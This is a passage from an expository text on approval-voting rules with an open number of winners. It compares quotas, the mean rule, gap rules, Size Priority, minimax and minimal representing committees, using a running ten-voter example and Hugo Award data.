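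Raising the quota only helps voters keep out paragraphs they don't want. At 75 per cent, any group with more than a quarter of the voters can block whatever it dislikes, and only P1 is accepted in the running example. Voters 8, 9 and 10 no longer have to accept P2 and P3, but they are no closer to getting P5 and P6, which all three approve.

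## Reading the cut-off from the scores

A quota is chosen independently of the votes. Kilgour and others have proposed rules that instead rank the items by approval score and use those scores to set the cut-off.

Lackner and Maly compare most of these rules and require every shortlisting rule to meet four basic axioms. *Anonymity* requires the rule to treat all voters alike, and *Neutrality* requires it to treat all items alike. *Efficiency* requires it to accept items from the top of the ranking down, so it chooses only where to stop. *Non-tiebreaking* requires it to accept all items with the same score or none of them, since an open size makes arbitrary tiebreaking unnecessary.

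With m items, a rule then has at most m + 1 possible outcomes, and ties remove some of them. Lackner and Maly use an example with ten voters and eight candidates, whose scores are 10, 10, 9, 8, 6, 3, 3 and 0. The two ties reduce the possible outcomes from nine to seven. The running example has no ties and keeps all nine. All the rules in this section are easy to compute because there are so few outcomes to check.

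| Rule | Where the list stops | Running example | Scores 10, 10, 9, 8, 6, 3, 3, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rule | at the average score | P1 to P4 | first 4 |
| Half the top score | at half the highest score | P1 to P4 | first 5 |
| First Majority | when the chosen items hold over half of all approvals | P1 to P3 | first 3 |
| Next-2 | at the first item that outscores the next two combined | P1 to P7 | first 7 |
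| Largest Gap | at the largest drop in score | P1 | first 5 |
| First 2-Gap | at the first drop of two or more | P1 | first 4 |
| First 3-Gap | at the first drop of three or more | all eight | first 5 |
| Size Priority from 3 | after three items, or later if that would split a tie | P1 to P3 | first 3 |
| Top-3-First-2-Gap | at the first drop of two or more, but after about three items at the latest | P1 | first 3 |

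Depending on the rule, the same ten ballots can produce a text of one to eight paragraphs. The running example is a hard case because its scores fall so evenly. If the scores were 9, 9, 8, 8, 1, 1, 1 and 1, every rule in the table would choose the first four paragraphs. A group can run several rules on its votes and see whether they agree. If they don't, the length of the text depends mostly on the choice of rule.

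### The mean rule

The mean rule chooses the items that score above the average for the pool. In the running example the average is 37/8 = 4.625, so the rule chooses P4, which has five approvals, but not P5, which has four.

In one of Duddy and colleagues' classroom examples of the mean rule, seven of ten teachers put the first student in the higher group, seven the second and six the third. Majority rule would put all three in the higher group, which fails to divide them. The average is 6⅔ votes per student, so the mean rule puts the third student in the lower group.

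Their main argument for the rule is that it makes the two groups as uniform as possible, as measured by the sum of the score differences between every pair of items in the same group. With all eight paragraphs in one group, the total is 91. Cutting after P4 reduces it to 23, compared with 26 after P3 and 28 after P5.

Duddy and colleagues prove that the average is always the best place to cut by showing that moving the cut increases the total difference within the two groups. Suppose the cut moves down past an item with a below-average score, putting that item in the upper group. The distances from the average to the scores above it add up to the same amount as the distances to the scores below it. Since the item lies below the average, its total distance to the upper group is greater than its total distance to the rest of the lower group. The move therefore adds more difference to the upper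 group than it removes from the lower one. The same argument in reverse applies to moving an above-average item into the lower group.

The theorem applies only to divisions in which nobody in the lower group outscores anyone in the upper group. Without that condition, the most uniform division of five students with scores 0, 2, 2, 2 and 5 would put the best and the worst student together.

Duddy and colleagues also show that the mean rule is the only rule that meets four conditions:

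- It treats all items alike.
- If there is only one voter, it returns that voter's own division.
- If each item has as many marks for it as against it, all items are tied.
- If one set of voters would put an item in the upper group, and a separate set would do the same or leave it tied, then both sets voting together put it in the upper group. The same holds for the lower group.

The proof assumes that the outcome is never the empty set or the whole pool. Majority rule also meets the four conditions, and the theorem excludes it only because it can select everything or nothing. If a group would accept an empty text, or all eight paragraphs, the theorem gives no reason to prefer the mean rule to majority rule.

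Brandl and Peters (2018), in *An axiomatic characterization of the Borda mean rule*, prove a similar result for voters who rank the items. An item's Borda score is the number of times a voter ranks it above another item minus the number of times a voter ranks it below one. The rule accepts the items with above-average scores. It too is the only rule that treats items alike and follows a lone voter, given two further conditions. The first is that if two separate sets of voters would accept some of the same divisions into accepted and rejected items, the combined electorate must accept exactly those divisions. The second is that an item that ties with every other item in pairwise majority votes may go in either group.

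Their proof does not cover approval ballots, but the two rules agree on them because an item's Borda score is then the number of items times its approval score minus the average approval score. For example, P4 gains 4 points from each of the five voters who approve it and loses 17 in total from the other five, so its Borda score is 3, which equals 8 × (5 − 4.625).

The mean rule treats the chosen and rejected paragraphs symmetrically. If every voter marked exactly the paragraphs they had left blank, the scores would be 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and the rule would choose P5 to P8, the paragraphs it had rejected. This symmetry suits a class better than a shortlist. Lackner and Maly leave the mean rule out of their comparison because they expect it to select about half of any pool.

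Whether an item scores above average can also be a poor guide to whether voters want it. If ten voters gave four paragraphs 10, 10, 10 and 9 approvals, the mean rule would drop the last one, even though nine voters approve it.

Voters can also move the average. Suppose voter 10, who does not approve P4, also marks P1, P2, P3 and P7. The total rises from 37 to 41 and the average to 5.125, so P4 drops out. The insincere marks do not hurt voter 10, since P1 to P3 were already in and P7 stays out with three approvals. Under a quota, voter 10 could not remove P4 this way.

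### A share of all approvals, or of the top score

*First Majority* chooses the smallest group of top scorers that together hold more than half of all approvals. P1 and P2 have 16 of the 37 and P3 brings the total to 22, so the text is P1 to P3. Kilgour reports that the rule emerged from a system of axioms. It needs no parameter and never produces a tie. The rule requires a majority of approvals rather than voters, so someone who approves four paragraphs adds four times as much to the total as someone who approves one.

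An item can lose its place under First Majority even when it gains support. Suppose six paragraphs have 5, 4, 3, 2, 2 and 2 approvals. The first two hold 9 of the 18 approvals, which is not quite a majority, so the third gets in. If a voter who had approved none of these three now approves them all, the scores become 6, 5, 4, 2, 2 and 2. The first two then hold 11 of the 21 approvals, and the third paragraph drops out. Lackner and Maly think that this kind of behaviour makes the rule hard to recommend for most purposes. A group also learns little about how much the voters liked the items from the number of items selected. In simulations by Faliszewski and colleagues, that number hardly changed with the number of voters or with how freely they approved.

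Lackner and Maly propose accepting every item whose score is close enough to the top score, for example more than half of it. This relative threshold is useful when top scores vary for reasons unrelated to quality. Its weakness is that whether the other items are accepted depends on the score of the most popular one. In the running example the top score is 9, so P4 is accepted with five approvals. If voter 10 also approved P1, the top score would be 10, and P4 would be rejected because five is not more than half of 10.

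These three rules ignore the number of voters. If ninety more people cast blank ballots in the running example, each rule would return the same text, although even P1 would be approved by only nine people in a hundred. A majority quota would return nothing. An award jury that needs nominees every year may prefer a rule that always selects some, but a group writing a binding text should probably add a minimum level of support.

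### Looking for a break in the scores

*Narrowing the Field in Elections* (Brams and Kilgour 2011) proposes the Next-Two rule as a better way to decide who advances to a runoff. If four candidates receive 31, 30, 29 and 10 per cent, a runoff between the top two excludes a third who did almost as well. The Next-Two rule admits candidates from the top down, stopping after the first who outscores the next two combined. In this example it admits three, because 30 is less than 29 + 10 but 29 is more than 10. In this version the last candidate never advances. Kilgour's more general *Next-r* rule compares each item with the next r combined, and it can return the whole pool if the last two items tie.

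Brams and Kilgour justify the rule with a three-candidate race. If the leader has no more than half the vote and the third candidate drops out, the runner-up could at least tie the leader by gaining all of that candidate's supporters. This argument assumes that each voter supports one candidate, but on approval ballots the same people may support both of the next two items. P2 and P3 have 13 approvals between them, more than P1's nine, so Next-2 continues past P1 even though those 13 approvals come from only seven people.

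Next-2 tends to return long lists when scores fall gradually, because it stops only where scores drop by roughly half. In the running example it stops only at P7, whose two approvals outnumber P8's one. Next-2 can also be unstable. Kilgour gives an example with scores 40, 20, 19, 12 and 9, where the first candidate wins alone because 40 is more than 20 + 19. With one more approval for the third candidate, Next-2 would select four.

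Lackner and Maly's *Largest Gap* rule selects every item above the biggest drop between neighbouring scores, or above the first such drop if several are equally big. In the running example that is the drop from 9 to 7, so only P1 gets in. If nobody approved P7 or P8, the biggest drop would instead be from P6's three approvals to zero, and the text would be P1 to P6, even though the votes on those six paragraphs were the same.

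*First k-Gap* stops at the first drop in score of at least k and returns the whole pool if there is none. The rule is meant to avoid separating items whose scores differ too little to matter, so the group has to decide what counts as a significant difference. Lackner and Maly suggest basing k on how often two equally good items would differ by k or more through chance alone. They calculate that with 100 voters, k must be at least 12 to keep that chance below one in ten.

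Ten voters provide much weaker evidence. If each voter approves each of two paragraphs with probability one half, the two scores will differ by two or more in about half of all votes, so the drop after P1 may mean very little. To keep the chance of a difference of k or more below one in ten, k would have to be 5. The running example has no drop that large, so the rule would return all eight paragraphs.

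Both gap rules are standard clustering algorithms, which sort data into groups of similar values. Each score starts in its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two closest clusters, measuring distance between their nearest members. If merging stops at two clusters, the upper one is the Largest Gap choice. If it stops when all clusters are at least k apart, the top one is the First k-Gap choice. In the running example, stopping at two clusters groups the scores from 7 to 1 and leaves the 9 by itself. Other measures of distance would give further rules, though Lackner and Maly note that clustering algorithms give all clusters equal importance, while a shortlist needs only the top one.

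Under *Size Priority*, the group ranks the possible list lengths, and the rule uses the most preferred one that does not split a tie. Until 2017 the Hugo Awards for science fiction used the order five, six, seven and so on for their shortlists. The rule is practical when an award needs a list of about a certain length, but the scores affect the length only through ties. Many ties at the bottom can make the list very long. If the scores are 9, 7, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 and the group wants at least three items, it gets all seven.

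*Top-s-First-k-Gap* uses the First k-Gap list if it has at most s items. Otherwise, it takes the top s items, plus any tied with the last of them. In the running example with s = 3, a required gap of two gives P1, and a required gap of three gives P1 to P3, whereas First 3-Gap alone would return all eight items.

### What the rules can guarantee

Lackner and Maly test the rules against further axioms, some of which conflict. *Unanimity* requires a rule to choose any item that every voter approves, and *Anti-Unanimity* requires it to reject any item that nobody approves. *ℓ-Stability* requires it to treat two items alike if their scores differ by less than ℓ.

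A rule can always meet all three if the number of voters, n, is greater than (ℓ − 1)(m − 1). When one item is approved by everyone and another by nobody, the scores fall from n to 0 in at most m − 1 steps. If n is above the bound, at least one step is ℓ or more, and the rule can cut there. With ten voters and eight items, a rule can always meet all three for ℓ = 2 but not for ℓ = 3. If the scores are 10, 8, 6, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, then 3-Stability ties each item to the next, so a rule that chooses the item everyone approves must also choose the one nobody approves.

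Three results pick out particular rules:

- A rule that judges an item only by who approves it, whatever the other scores, must be a quota. This is the axiom of *Independence*.
- If a rule must be efficient, never split a tie and always choose something, the shortest possible list is the item or items with the highest score.
- If it must also be k-stable, the shortest possible list is the First k-Gap list. Some top scorer has to be on it, each item brings in the next one if the difference is below k, and nothing brings in the items after the first large enough gap.

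*Superset Monotonicity* requires the chosen set to stay the same when a voter who approved none of its items switches to approving all of them, perhaps along with others. First k-Gap satisfies this, as do Top-s-First-k-Gap and the form of Size Priority that tries increasingly large sizes. Quotas fail because the voter's other new approvals can lift another item over the quota. Largest Gap also fails. If the scores are 2, 1 and 0, it chooses only the first item, but if a voter who had approved nothing then approves the first two, the scores become 3, 2 and 0 and it chooses both.

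The rules also differ in how they respond when losing items leave the pool or when someone adds a copy of an item.

### Simulated voters and the Hugo Awards

Lackner and Maly simulated elections with 100 voters and 30 candidates to see how often a short list keeps the best candidate. Each candidate had a quality between 0 and 1, usually around 0.75, and each voter approved a candidate with a probability equal to its quality. The simulation then added noise, which moved all these probabilities towards one half, so that at full noise the votes contained no information. In a second model, some voters were biased against about half the candidates, always including the best one, and were half as likely as other voters to approve them. Lackner and Maly ran 1,000 elections for each level of noise or bias.

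Choosing only the top scorers gave lists of about one candidate and often missed the best one as noise increased. A majority quota kept the best candidate until noise reached about 0.8, but its lists were long because most candidates had a quality above one half. Largest Gap also gave long lists when there was little noise. Under both the majority quota and Largest Gap, lists became shorter as the votes became less reliable, when they should have become longer. Size Priority from four gave lists of about four and kept the best candidate much more often than choosing only the top scorers did.

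First 5-Gap was the only rule whose lists grew substantially as noise increased. Noise brings the scores closer together, so gaps of five become rarer and the rule keeps more candidates. No rule adjusted to bias in this way. Under bias, Lackner and Maly could recommend only Size Priority, because a fixed number of places gives an underrated candidate some chance of getting in. Both models measure whether one best candidate survives, which is what matters for a shortlist with a second round. They give little evidence of whether a text of several paragraphs is good.

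Lackner and Maly collected real votes from 78 Hugo Award elections held from 2018 to 2021. Members nominate up to five works in each category, and a larger set of voters later picks the winner from a shortlist that usually has six works. The winner was always among the seven works with the most nominations.

| Rule | Average length | Lists that include the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Size Priority from 7 | 7.21 | 78 of 78 |
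| Top-7, cut at a gap of 27 to 30% of voters | 7.05 | 78 of 78 |
| Size Priority from 6 | 6.09 | 77 of 78 |
| Top-6, cut at a gap of 27 to 30% of voters | 5.96 | 77 of 78 |

A list of about seven works kept every winner, and a list of about six lost one. Adding a gap rule to the seven-work list shortened the 78 lists by only 12 places in total. Lackner and Maly chose the gap sizes by trying many values on these same elections, so the reduction might be smaller in other years. The data also make short lists look better than they would otherwise, because a work could win only if it was on the official shortlist, which mostly contained works with many nominations. But organized voting had caused trouble at the Hugos, so nominations may have predicted the final vote less well there than in other awards.

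First Majority and thresholds relative to the top score also did well on the Hugo data. Fixed quotas did worse because the leading work's share of nominations varied a lot between categories.

Lackner and Maly recommend three rules: Size Priority if the length matters or the voters may be unreliable, Top-s-First-k-Gap if the voters are likely to judge well, and a quota for honours such as the Hall of Fame. They did not consider strategic voting, which they think could lead to different advice. Strategic voting matters for an open group writing a text, because its members often have a stake in particular paragraphs.

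More recently, Elkind, Han and Xia (2026) still found little principled research on the subject. Their paper, *Shortlisting*, sets out questions but does not test any rules. They argue that a shortlist should be judged by the final decision voters make from it and by the effort it takes them to consider it. A longer list makes a good decision easier to reach but gives voters more to read. Checking whether the Hugo winner made the list is a simple way to judge a shortlist by the final decision.

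In one of their examples, four voters each have a different favourite among projects A to D, and all four have E as their second choice. The city wants a shortlist of four projects and will fund two. A shortlist designed for proportional representation would be A to D, but any fair pair of funded projects would have to include E. Ranking by score avoids this mistake, because if each voter approves their top two, E has four approvals and the others have one each. But none of the cut-off rules returns four projects. The mean rule and Largest Gap choose E alone, which is too few to fund two, while First Majority and Size Priority from four return all five.

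## Scoring whole sets: size penalties, set majorities and the worst-off voter

The cut-off rules use only the list of approval scores, which doesn't show that voters 8, 9 and 10 agree on P5 and P6, or that voter 10 approves nothing in the majority text. Other rules score every possible set and return the one with the best score. Some of these need only the approval scores, while others depend on which approvals came from the same ballot.

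### Dividing by the size of the set

Larger sets get more approvals, so one correction is to divide a set's total by its size. Kilgour considers a rule of this kind, *capped satisfaction approval*, which he and Marshall had introduced for committees of fixed size. If the size is open, the rule nearly always returns a single item, because a set's score is the average of its items' approval scores and can't be higher than the highest of them. In the running example, P1 alone scores 9, while P1 and P2 together score (9 + 7)/2 = 8. The rule can return a larger set only when items tie for first place. Using net approvals doesn't help, because the score is still an average.

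Faliszewski and colleagues therefore weaken the penalty. Their *q-NCSA* rules divide a set's net approval by |S|^q, where |S| is the number of items in the set and q is between 0 and 1. Setting q = 0 removes the penalty, leaving net approval, while q = 1 applies it in full.

| Text | Net approval (q = 0) | q = 0.5 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 8 | 8.00 | **8.00** |
| P1, P2 | 12 | **8.49** | 6.00 |
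| P1 to P3 | **14** | 8.08 | 4.67 |
| P1 to P4 | **14** | 7.00 | 3.50 |
| P1 to P5 | 12 | 5.37 | 2.40 |

The penalty works like a threshold that depends on the other items. If k items have a combined net approval of N, adding another raises the score only if its own net approval is more than N × ((1 + 1/k)^q − 1). With q = 0 this threshold is zero, as under majority rule. With q = 1 it is the average net approval of the items already in the set. With q = 0.5, the threshold for P2 is 3.3, and P2 is included because its net approval is 4. The threshold for P3 is 2.7, and P3 is left out because its net approval is only 2, although six of the ten voters approve it. If nobody had written P1, the threshold for P3 would be lower and the text would be P2 and P3. A very popular paragraph can therefore keep out another one that most voters want.

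In the running example, the text has three paragraphs if q is below about 0.38, two if q is between 0.38 and 0.58, and one if q is higher. Kilgour wanted rules that don't rely on arbitrary thresholds, but someone still has to choose q. However, q is easier to handle in q-NCSA than when the same exponent is applied to plain approvals, where the text is P1 alone at q = 0.85 but grows to six paragraphs at q = 0.5. Faliszewski and colleagues simulated both versions and concluded that the plain one would be very difficult to tune, whereas q-NCSA might be robust enough for practical use.

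Kilgour's *net satisfaction approval* has no such parameter. Each voter divides one point equally among the items they approve and one negative point equally among the rest. Voter 10, for example, gives 1/3 to each of P5, P6 and P8 and −1/5 to each of the other five. The totals are 2.22 for P1, 1.18 for P2, 0.65 for P3, 0.15 for P4 and −0.25 for P5, and the last three are lower still. A set's score is the sum of its items' totals, so the best text contains the items with positive totals, P1 to P4.

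This is the mean rule with unequal voter weights. Each voter's points add up to zero, so the items' totals do too, and a total is positive exactly when it is above average. In a pool of m items, a ballot with a marks has weight m/(a(m − a)), which is smallest for a voter who approves half the pool. With eight paragraphs, a ballot with one mark or seven marks weighs more than twice as much as a ballot with four. The rule also shares the mean rule's strategic weakness, since marking one item changes the threshold for all the others.

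### Counting the voters who back a set

Under Fishburn and Pekeč's threshold rules, a voter backs a set if they approve enough of it, and the set with the most backers wins. The group chooses how much is enough. If one approved item is enough, every set in which each voter approves at least one item ties for first. If voters must approve the whole set, the rule returns only items with the highest approval score, which in the running example means P1 alone.

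The most interesting threshold is one-half. If an unwanted paragraph harms a voter as much as a wanted one helps, a voter who approves at least half of a text is no worse off with it than with no text. For a binding text, the rule then picks the version that leaves the fewest voters preferring no text. The majority text of P1 to P3 has seven backers, because voters 8 and 9 approve only one of its paragraphs and voter 10 approves none.

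Some other texts have all ten voters behind them:

- two paragraphs: P1 and P5, or one of five other pairs;
- four paragraphs: P1, P2, P5 and P6, or one of five other sets;
- six paragraphs: P1, P2, P3, P5, P6 and P8.

Voters 1 to 5 and voter 10 have no approved paragraph in common, so a text that satisfies all of them must take half its paragraphs from P1 to P4 and the other half from P5, P6 and P8. That is why the sizes are all even. (The empty set has to be ruled out separately, because everybody trivially approves half of nothing.)

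The rule gives thirteen winning texts and no reason to prefer two paragraphs to six. Taking the smallest still leaves six pairs. One of them is P1 and P8, although only voter 10 approves P8. P4, which half the voters approve, is in none of the thirteen. Summed distance to the ballots doesn't produce a single winner either, because the text with P1 and P5 and the text with P1, P2, P5 and P6 tie at 31. Fishburn and Pekeč expected winning sets to be "of moderate size", but a group using this rule here would still have to decide how long its text should be.

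Part of the difficulty is that a voter must approve a larger share of an odd-sized set. The voter must approve two paragraphs out of three and three out of five, but only one out of two and two out of four. Faliszewski and colleagues observe that adding any item to a winning set of odd size leaves it winning. If voter 10 did not vote, all nine remaining voters would support P1 alone. They would also all support P1 together with P8, although none of them approves P8.

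Kilgour also lists a strict version, in which a voter backs a set only if they approve more than half of it. This removes that oddity but favours odd sizes. No text can now satisfy both voter 1 and voter 10, so a text can have at most nine backers. Five texts reach nine: P1 alone; P1, P2 and P5; P1, P2 and P6; P1, P3 and P5; and P1, P2, P3, P5 and P6. The size could still be one, three or five.

Both versions are better than majority rule at avoiding a text that most voters dislike. In the earlier example, two of five voters approve all three paragraphs and the other three approve a different one each. Majority rule accepts all three paragraphs, a text that only two voters back. The one-half threshold selects any two of the paragraphs, which four voters back.

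### Keeping the worst-off voter close

A threshold rule counts only whether each voter backs a set, so it ignores how badly the set suits those who don't. Minimax approval voting accounts for this by choosing the set whose largest Hamming distance to any ballot is smallest, whereas majority rule minimizes the sum of the distances.

| | Majority text: P1, P2, P3 | P1, P2, P5 | P1 to P4 |
|---|---|---|---|
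| Voters 1 to 5 (each) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Voter 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Voter 7 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Voter 8 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Voter 9 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Voter 10 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| **Largest distance** | **6** | **4** | **7** |
| **Sum** | **23** | **27** | **23** |

For any text, the furthest ballot is at least 4 away. The ballots of voters 1 and 10 differ on seven paragraphs, so the distances from any text to these two ballots add up to at least 7, and one of them must be at least 4. The text consisting of P1, P2 and P5 is at most 4 away from every ballot. It is two steps closer to voter 10 than the majority text is, and two steps further from each of voters 1 to 6.

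Twenty of the 256 possible texts have a largest distance of 4, and they range from six paragraphs to none. The empty text is among them because nobody marked more than four paragraphs. It ties with the text made up of P1 and P5, although voters 7, 8 and 9 are each two steps closer to that text and nobody is further from it than from the empty one. Brams and colleagues acknowledge that minimax sets can be worse than another set for some voters and better for none, and they ask whether summed distance should break ties. In the running example, that tie-break would select P1, P2 and P5 and rule out all texts with this defect.

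### The case for minimax

Brams and colleagues appeal to the philosopher John Rawls's criterion of making the worst-off person as well off as possible. They don't want any voter to be too far from the committee, even if the average voter is a little less satisfied as a result. They recommend the procedure to universities and professional societies, and for choosing councils and cabinets in countries divided into factions.

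Caragiannis, Kalaitzis and Markakis, in *Approximation Algorithms and Mechanism Design for Minimax Approval Voting*, give an example with two places to fill. The ballots are {a, b, e}, {a, b}, {a, b, c, d} and {c, d, e}. Choosing a and b, the candidates with the most approvals, gives distances of 1, 0, 2 and 5 from the four voters. Choosing a and c instead gives distances of 3, 2, 2 and 3, and the fourth voter now gets one approved candidate.

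The argument seems strongest when any participant can walk away. A country that finds a treaty too far from its position can refuse to sign, so negotiators have a practical reason to care about the least satisfied party. Brams and colleagues report that a simplified version of minimax would have produced a different outcome from the one 32 countries reached in their 1954 negotiations on oil pollution. The comparison doesn't show whether that outcome would have been better or whether more countries would have accepted it.

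Brams also proposed the method for the United States Congress, where a twelve-member "super committee" with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans had failed to agree on budget cuts. Pacific Standard's *Brams: Let Congress Select Super Committees* describes his suggestion that the full houses, instead of party leaders, choose such committees by minimax.

Minimax can pass over popular candidates. On the ballots from the Game Theory Society's 2003 election, the eight minimax winners would have been the top four candidates and those ranked 9th, 11th, 13th and 15th. The fifth-ranked candidate would have lost despite being approved by a majority. With the number of seats fixed at twelve, the winners would have included the candidate with the fewest approvals, 31 from 161 voters, because leaving that candidate out would have put some voters too far from the council. Brams and colleagues regard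 this as better representation, but it would be hard to defend for an honours list.

### One extreme ballot

The result under plain minimax doesn't depend on how many people cast each ballot. If a thousand people approved P1 to P4 and one person approved P5 to P8, every winning text would have to contain equally many paragraphs from each half, or none at all. Electowiki's *Minimax approval* has an example with six seats in which 100 voters approve A, B and C, another 100 approve D, E and F, and one voter approves G, H and I. A proportional rule elects A to F, while minimax gives the single voter two seats, the same as each group of 100.

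When the size is open, only the empty set wins, because it is three steps from every ballot and any other set is at least four steps from some ballot. The same happens whenever three or more voters mark equally many items and no two of them mark the same item. Voters choosing from a long list of paragraphs might easily cast such ballots.

Brams and colleagues construct a case in which almost every voter would object to the minimax committee. Ten voters each approve a different three of five candidates, and an eleventh approves nobody. Six of the eleven voters approve each candidate, so majority rule elects all five, but the minimax committee is empty. Each of the ten is at distance 3 from the empty committee and distance 2 from the full one, so the empty committee is worse for ten voters and better for one. They concede that if the aggrieved voters are only an isolated minority, it may be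 preferable to represent the large majority better.

### Proximity weights

To reduce the influence of outliers, Brams and colleagues multiply each distance by a *proximity weight* before finding the largest. The weight of a ballot is the number of voters who cast it, divided by the sum of its distances to all the voters' ballots. Ballots that many people cast, or that resemble other people's, therefore count for more. The weights in the running example are as follows.

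| Ballot | Voters | Summed distance to all ballots | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters 1 to 5 | 5 | 23 | 0.217 |
| Voter 6 | 1 | 29 | 0.034 |
| Voter 7 | 1 | 27 | 0.037 |
| Voter 8 | 1 | 35 | 0.029 |
| Voter 9 | 1 | 41 | 0.024 |
| Voter 10 | 1 | 51 | 0.020 |

The winner is now P1 to P4, exactly the text that voters 1 to 5 marked. Any other text is at least one step from their ballot, a weighted distance of at least 0.217. With P1 to P4, the largest weighted distance is voter 9's, 6/41 = 0.146. Voter 10 is seven steps from this text, even further than under majority rule, so in this case the correction defeats the purpose of the method.

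The result depends on voters 1 to 5 having cast identical ballots, because the formula merges those ballots into one with five times the weight. If it treated them as five separate ballots, each would have a weight of 1/23, and the text containing P1 and P2 would tie with the text containing P1, P2, P3 and P5. A group that agrees on every mark has far more influence than an equally large group whose members differ on one item each. In the Game Theory Society's election almost every ballot was different, so merging hardly mattered, but it could matter a lot in a vote on few items or if some voters coordinate.

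Brams and colleagues also checked the influence of the member who approved all 24 candidates. Removing that ballot changed neither the eight winners chosen when the size was open nor the twelve chosen when it was fixed. They infer that single outliers are unlikely to matter in elections with a hundred or more voters. One outlier in one election is weak evidence for that, and the check covers only the weighted version.

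### Insincere ballots

Minimax gives voters a reason to exaggerate even if they judge each item separately, whereas a quota does not. In *Some Results on Approximating the Minimax Solution in Approval Voting*, LeGrand, Markakis and Mehta describe a general method in which a voter also approves candidates that most people reject and that have little chance of winning. This moves the voter's ballot further from everyone else's, so the rule compensates by giving the voter more of what they really want.

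Voter 9 could do this in the running example. With sincere ballots, and summed distance as the tie-break, the winning text is P1, P2 and P5, which is three steps from voter 9's ballot of P1, P5, P6 and P7. Suppose voter 9 drops P1, which is safe anyway, and adds P8, which hardly anyone wants. The ballot is now P5 to P8 and differs from that of voters 1 to 5 on all eight paragraphs. The text with P1, P2 and P5 is five steps from this new ballot, so it no longer wins. Instead, the text with P1 and P5 ties with the text with P1, P2, P5 and P6. Both include P1 and are only two steps from what voter 9 really wants.

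Brams and colleagues prove that voters can manipulate minimax but think that doing so would be virtually impossible in practice. A voter would need to know how the others intend to vote, and would then have to solve a hard computing problem, since finding a minimax set is NP-hard. These obstacles are real in a secret ballot on 24 candidates, but much smaller when ten colleagues vote on eight paragraphs, because a computer can quickly check all 256 texts and the colleagues probably know one another's opinions. A voter who follows the general method needs only a fair idea of which paragraphs are unpopular, though the method won't always work.

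Preventing insincere voting has drawbacks. LeGrand and colleagues point out that nobody has a reason to lie under a rule that picks one voter and returns their ballot, but this makes that voter a dictator. When the size is open, the rule's largest distance is never more than twice the best possible. For committees of a fixed size k, Caragiannis and colleagues prove that no rule immune to insincere voting can guarantee a largest distance below 2 − 2/(k + 1) times the best possible, which is 1.5 times for three seats. Electing the k candidates with the most approvals, with a fixed order for breaking ties, is immune and stays within 3 − 2/(k + 1) times the best, or 2.5 times for three seats.

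## The smallest set that gives every voter something

Minimax limits how far the text can be from any ballot. A more modest aim is for every voter to approve at least one paragraph. The whole pool achieves this if everyone has marked something, but a smaller set may be enough. The *minimal representing committee* rule returns the smallest sets in which every voter who marked anything approves at least one item. Faliszewski and colleagues recommend it for small groups of representatives, such as the focus group described earlier. Brams and Kilgour had already described the same sets in *Satisfaction Approval Voting* (2010).

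In the running example, P1 comes closest to representing everyone alone, but it misses voter 10. Voters 1 and 10 have no approved paragraph in common, so the text needs at least two. Six pairs are enough:

- P1 with P5, P6 or P8
- P2 with P5 or P6
- P3 with P5

The one-half threshold rule returned the same pairs, but it also returned texts of four and six paragraphs. The smallest-set rule uses the votes to fix the length at two paragraphs, without a quota or a size penalty.

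The size of the smallest set depends on how much the ballots overlap. One item is enough if every voter approves it, but if no two voters approve the same item, the set needs one item per voter. The number of voters matters less when they approve items at random. Faliszewski and colleagues simulated elections with 20 items in which each voter approved each item with probability one half. The smallest sets had 2.63 items on average with 20 voters and 4.08 with 100, because each new item reaches about half of the voters whom the others miss. The set would need more items if some voters had unusual interests.

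### The fixed-size relative

Chamberlin and Courant proposed a similar rule in 1983 for committees of a fixed size. In its original form, voters rank the candidates, and each voter judges a committee by the member they rank highest. The approval version returns the k items that represent as many voters as possible. *Diverse Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Chingoma, Grossi and colleagues, 2026) calls it the only established way of formalizing diversity in committee elections.

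For k = 1, the Chamberlin–Courant rule chooses P1, which represents nine of the ten voters. For k = 2, it returns the six pairs above. The minimal representing committee rule in effect raises k until every voter is represented. If the group insisted on three paragraphs, any third paragraph would be equally good under Chamberlin–Courant, so P1, P5 and P8 would tie with P1, P2 and P5.

Brams and Kilgour object that the smallest representative set has the required k members "only by chance", so an election with k seats would have to add or remove members. This objection does not apply when the number of winners is not fixed.

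Kilgour uses a different correction for size. He counts the voters who approve at least one item in the set and subtracts those who leave at least one item unapproved. The result equals the number who approve the whole set minus the number who approve none of it. In the running example, P1 alone wins with 9 − 1 = 8. Adding P5 would represent voter 10, but only voters 7, 8 and 9 approve both items, so the score would fall to 3. With this penalty, the winning set may therefore leave some voters unrepresented.

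### Adding one item at a time

Finding a smallest representing set is NP-hard, but there is a simple greedy method. It chooses the item with the most approvals, sets aside the voters who approve it, and repeats this with the remaining voters until none are left. In the running example it takes P1, which leaves only voter 10, for whom P5, P6 and P8 are equally good.

The greedy method can return more items than necessary. In an example from Brams and Kilgour, five voters approve a and b, five approve a and c, four approve only b and three approve only c. The method starts with a, which has ten approvals, and then adds b and c to represent the remaining seven voters. But b and c alone represent all 17 voters. Checking at the end whether any item is unnecessary would fix this case, though not every case.

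In the simulations by Faliszewski and colleagues, the greedy sets were on average at most 8 per cent larger than the smallest sets when there were 20 voters, and at most 11 per cent larger when there were 100.

The greedy method also has a guarantee when it is stopped early. If some s items represent everyone, then at each step at least one of them represents at least 1/s of the voters who are still unrepresented, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After s steps, at most (1 − 1/s)^s of the voters remain unrepresented, which is always less than 37 per cent. Chingoma and colleagues note that no fast method can guarantee better coverage for a fixed number of items unless P = NP.

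### Breaking the ties

The six pairs are not equally attractive, since P8 has only one approval. The obvious tie-break is the total number of approvals, which is 13 for P1 and P5, 12 for P1 and P6, 11 for P2 and P5, and 10 for the other three pairs. Every pair gives each of the ten voters at least one approved paragraph, so the total minus ten is the number of voters who approve both paragraphs in the pair.

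Brams and Kilgour mention two ways to enlarge a representative set that is too small for the available seats. One gives as many voters as possible a second approved item, and the other maximizes total satisfaction, as satisfaction approval voting does. Both select P1 and P5 when used as tie-breaks.

Even with a good tie-break, the text violates Efficiency, because it includes P5 and omits the more popular P2, P3 and P4.

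### One voter can force an item in

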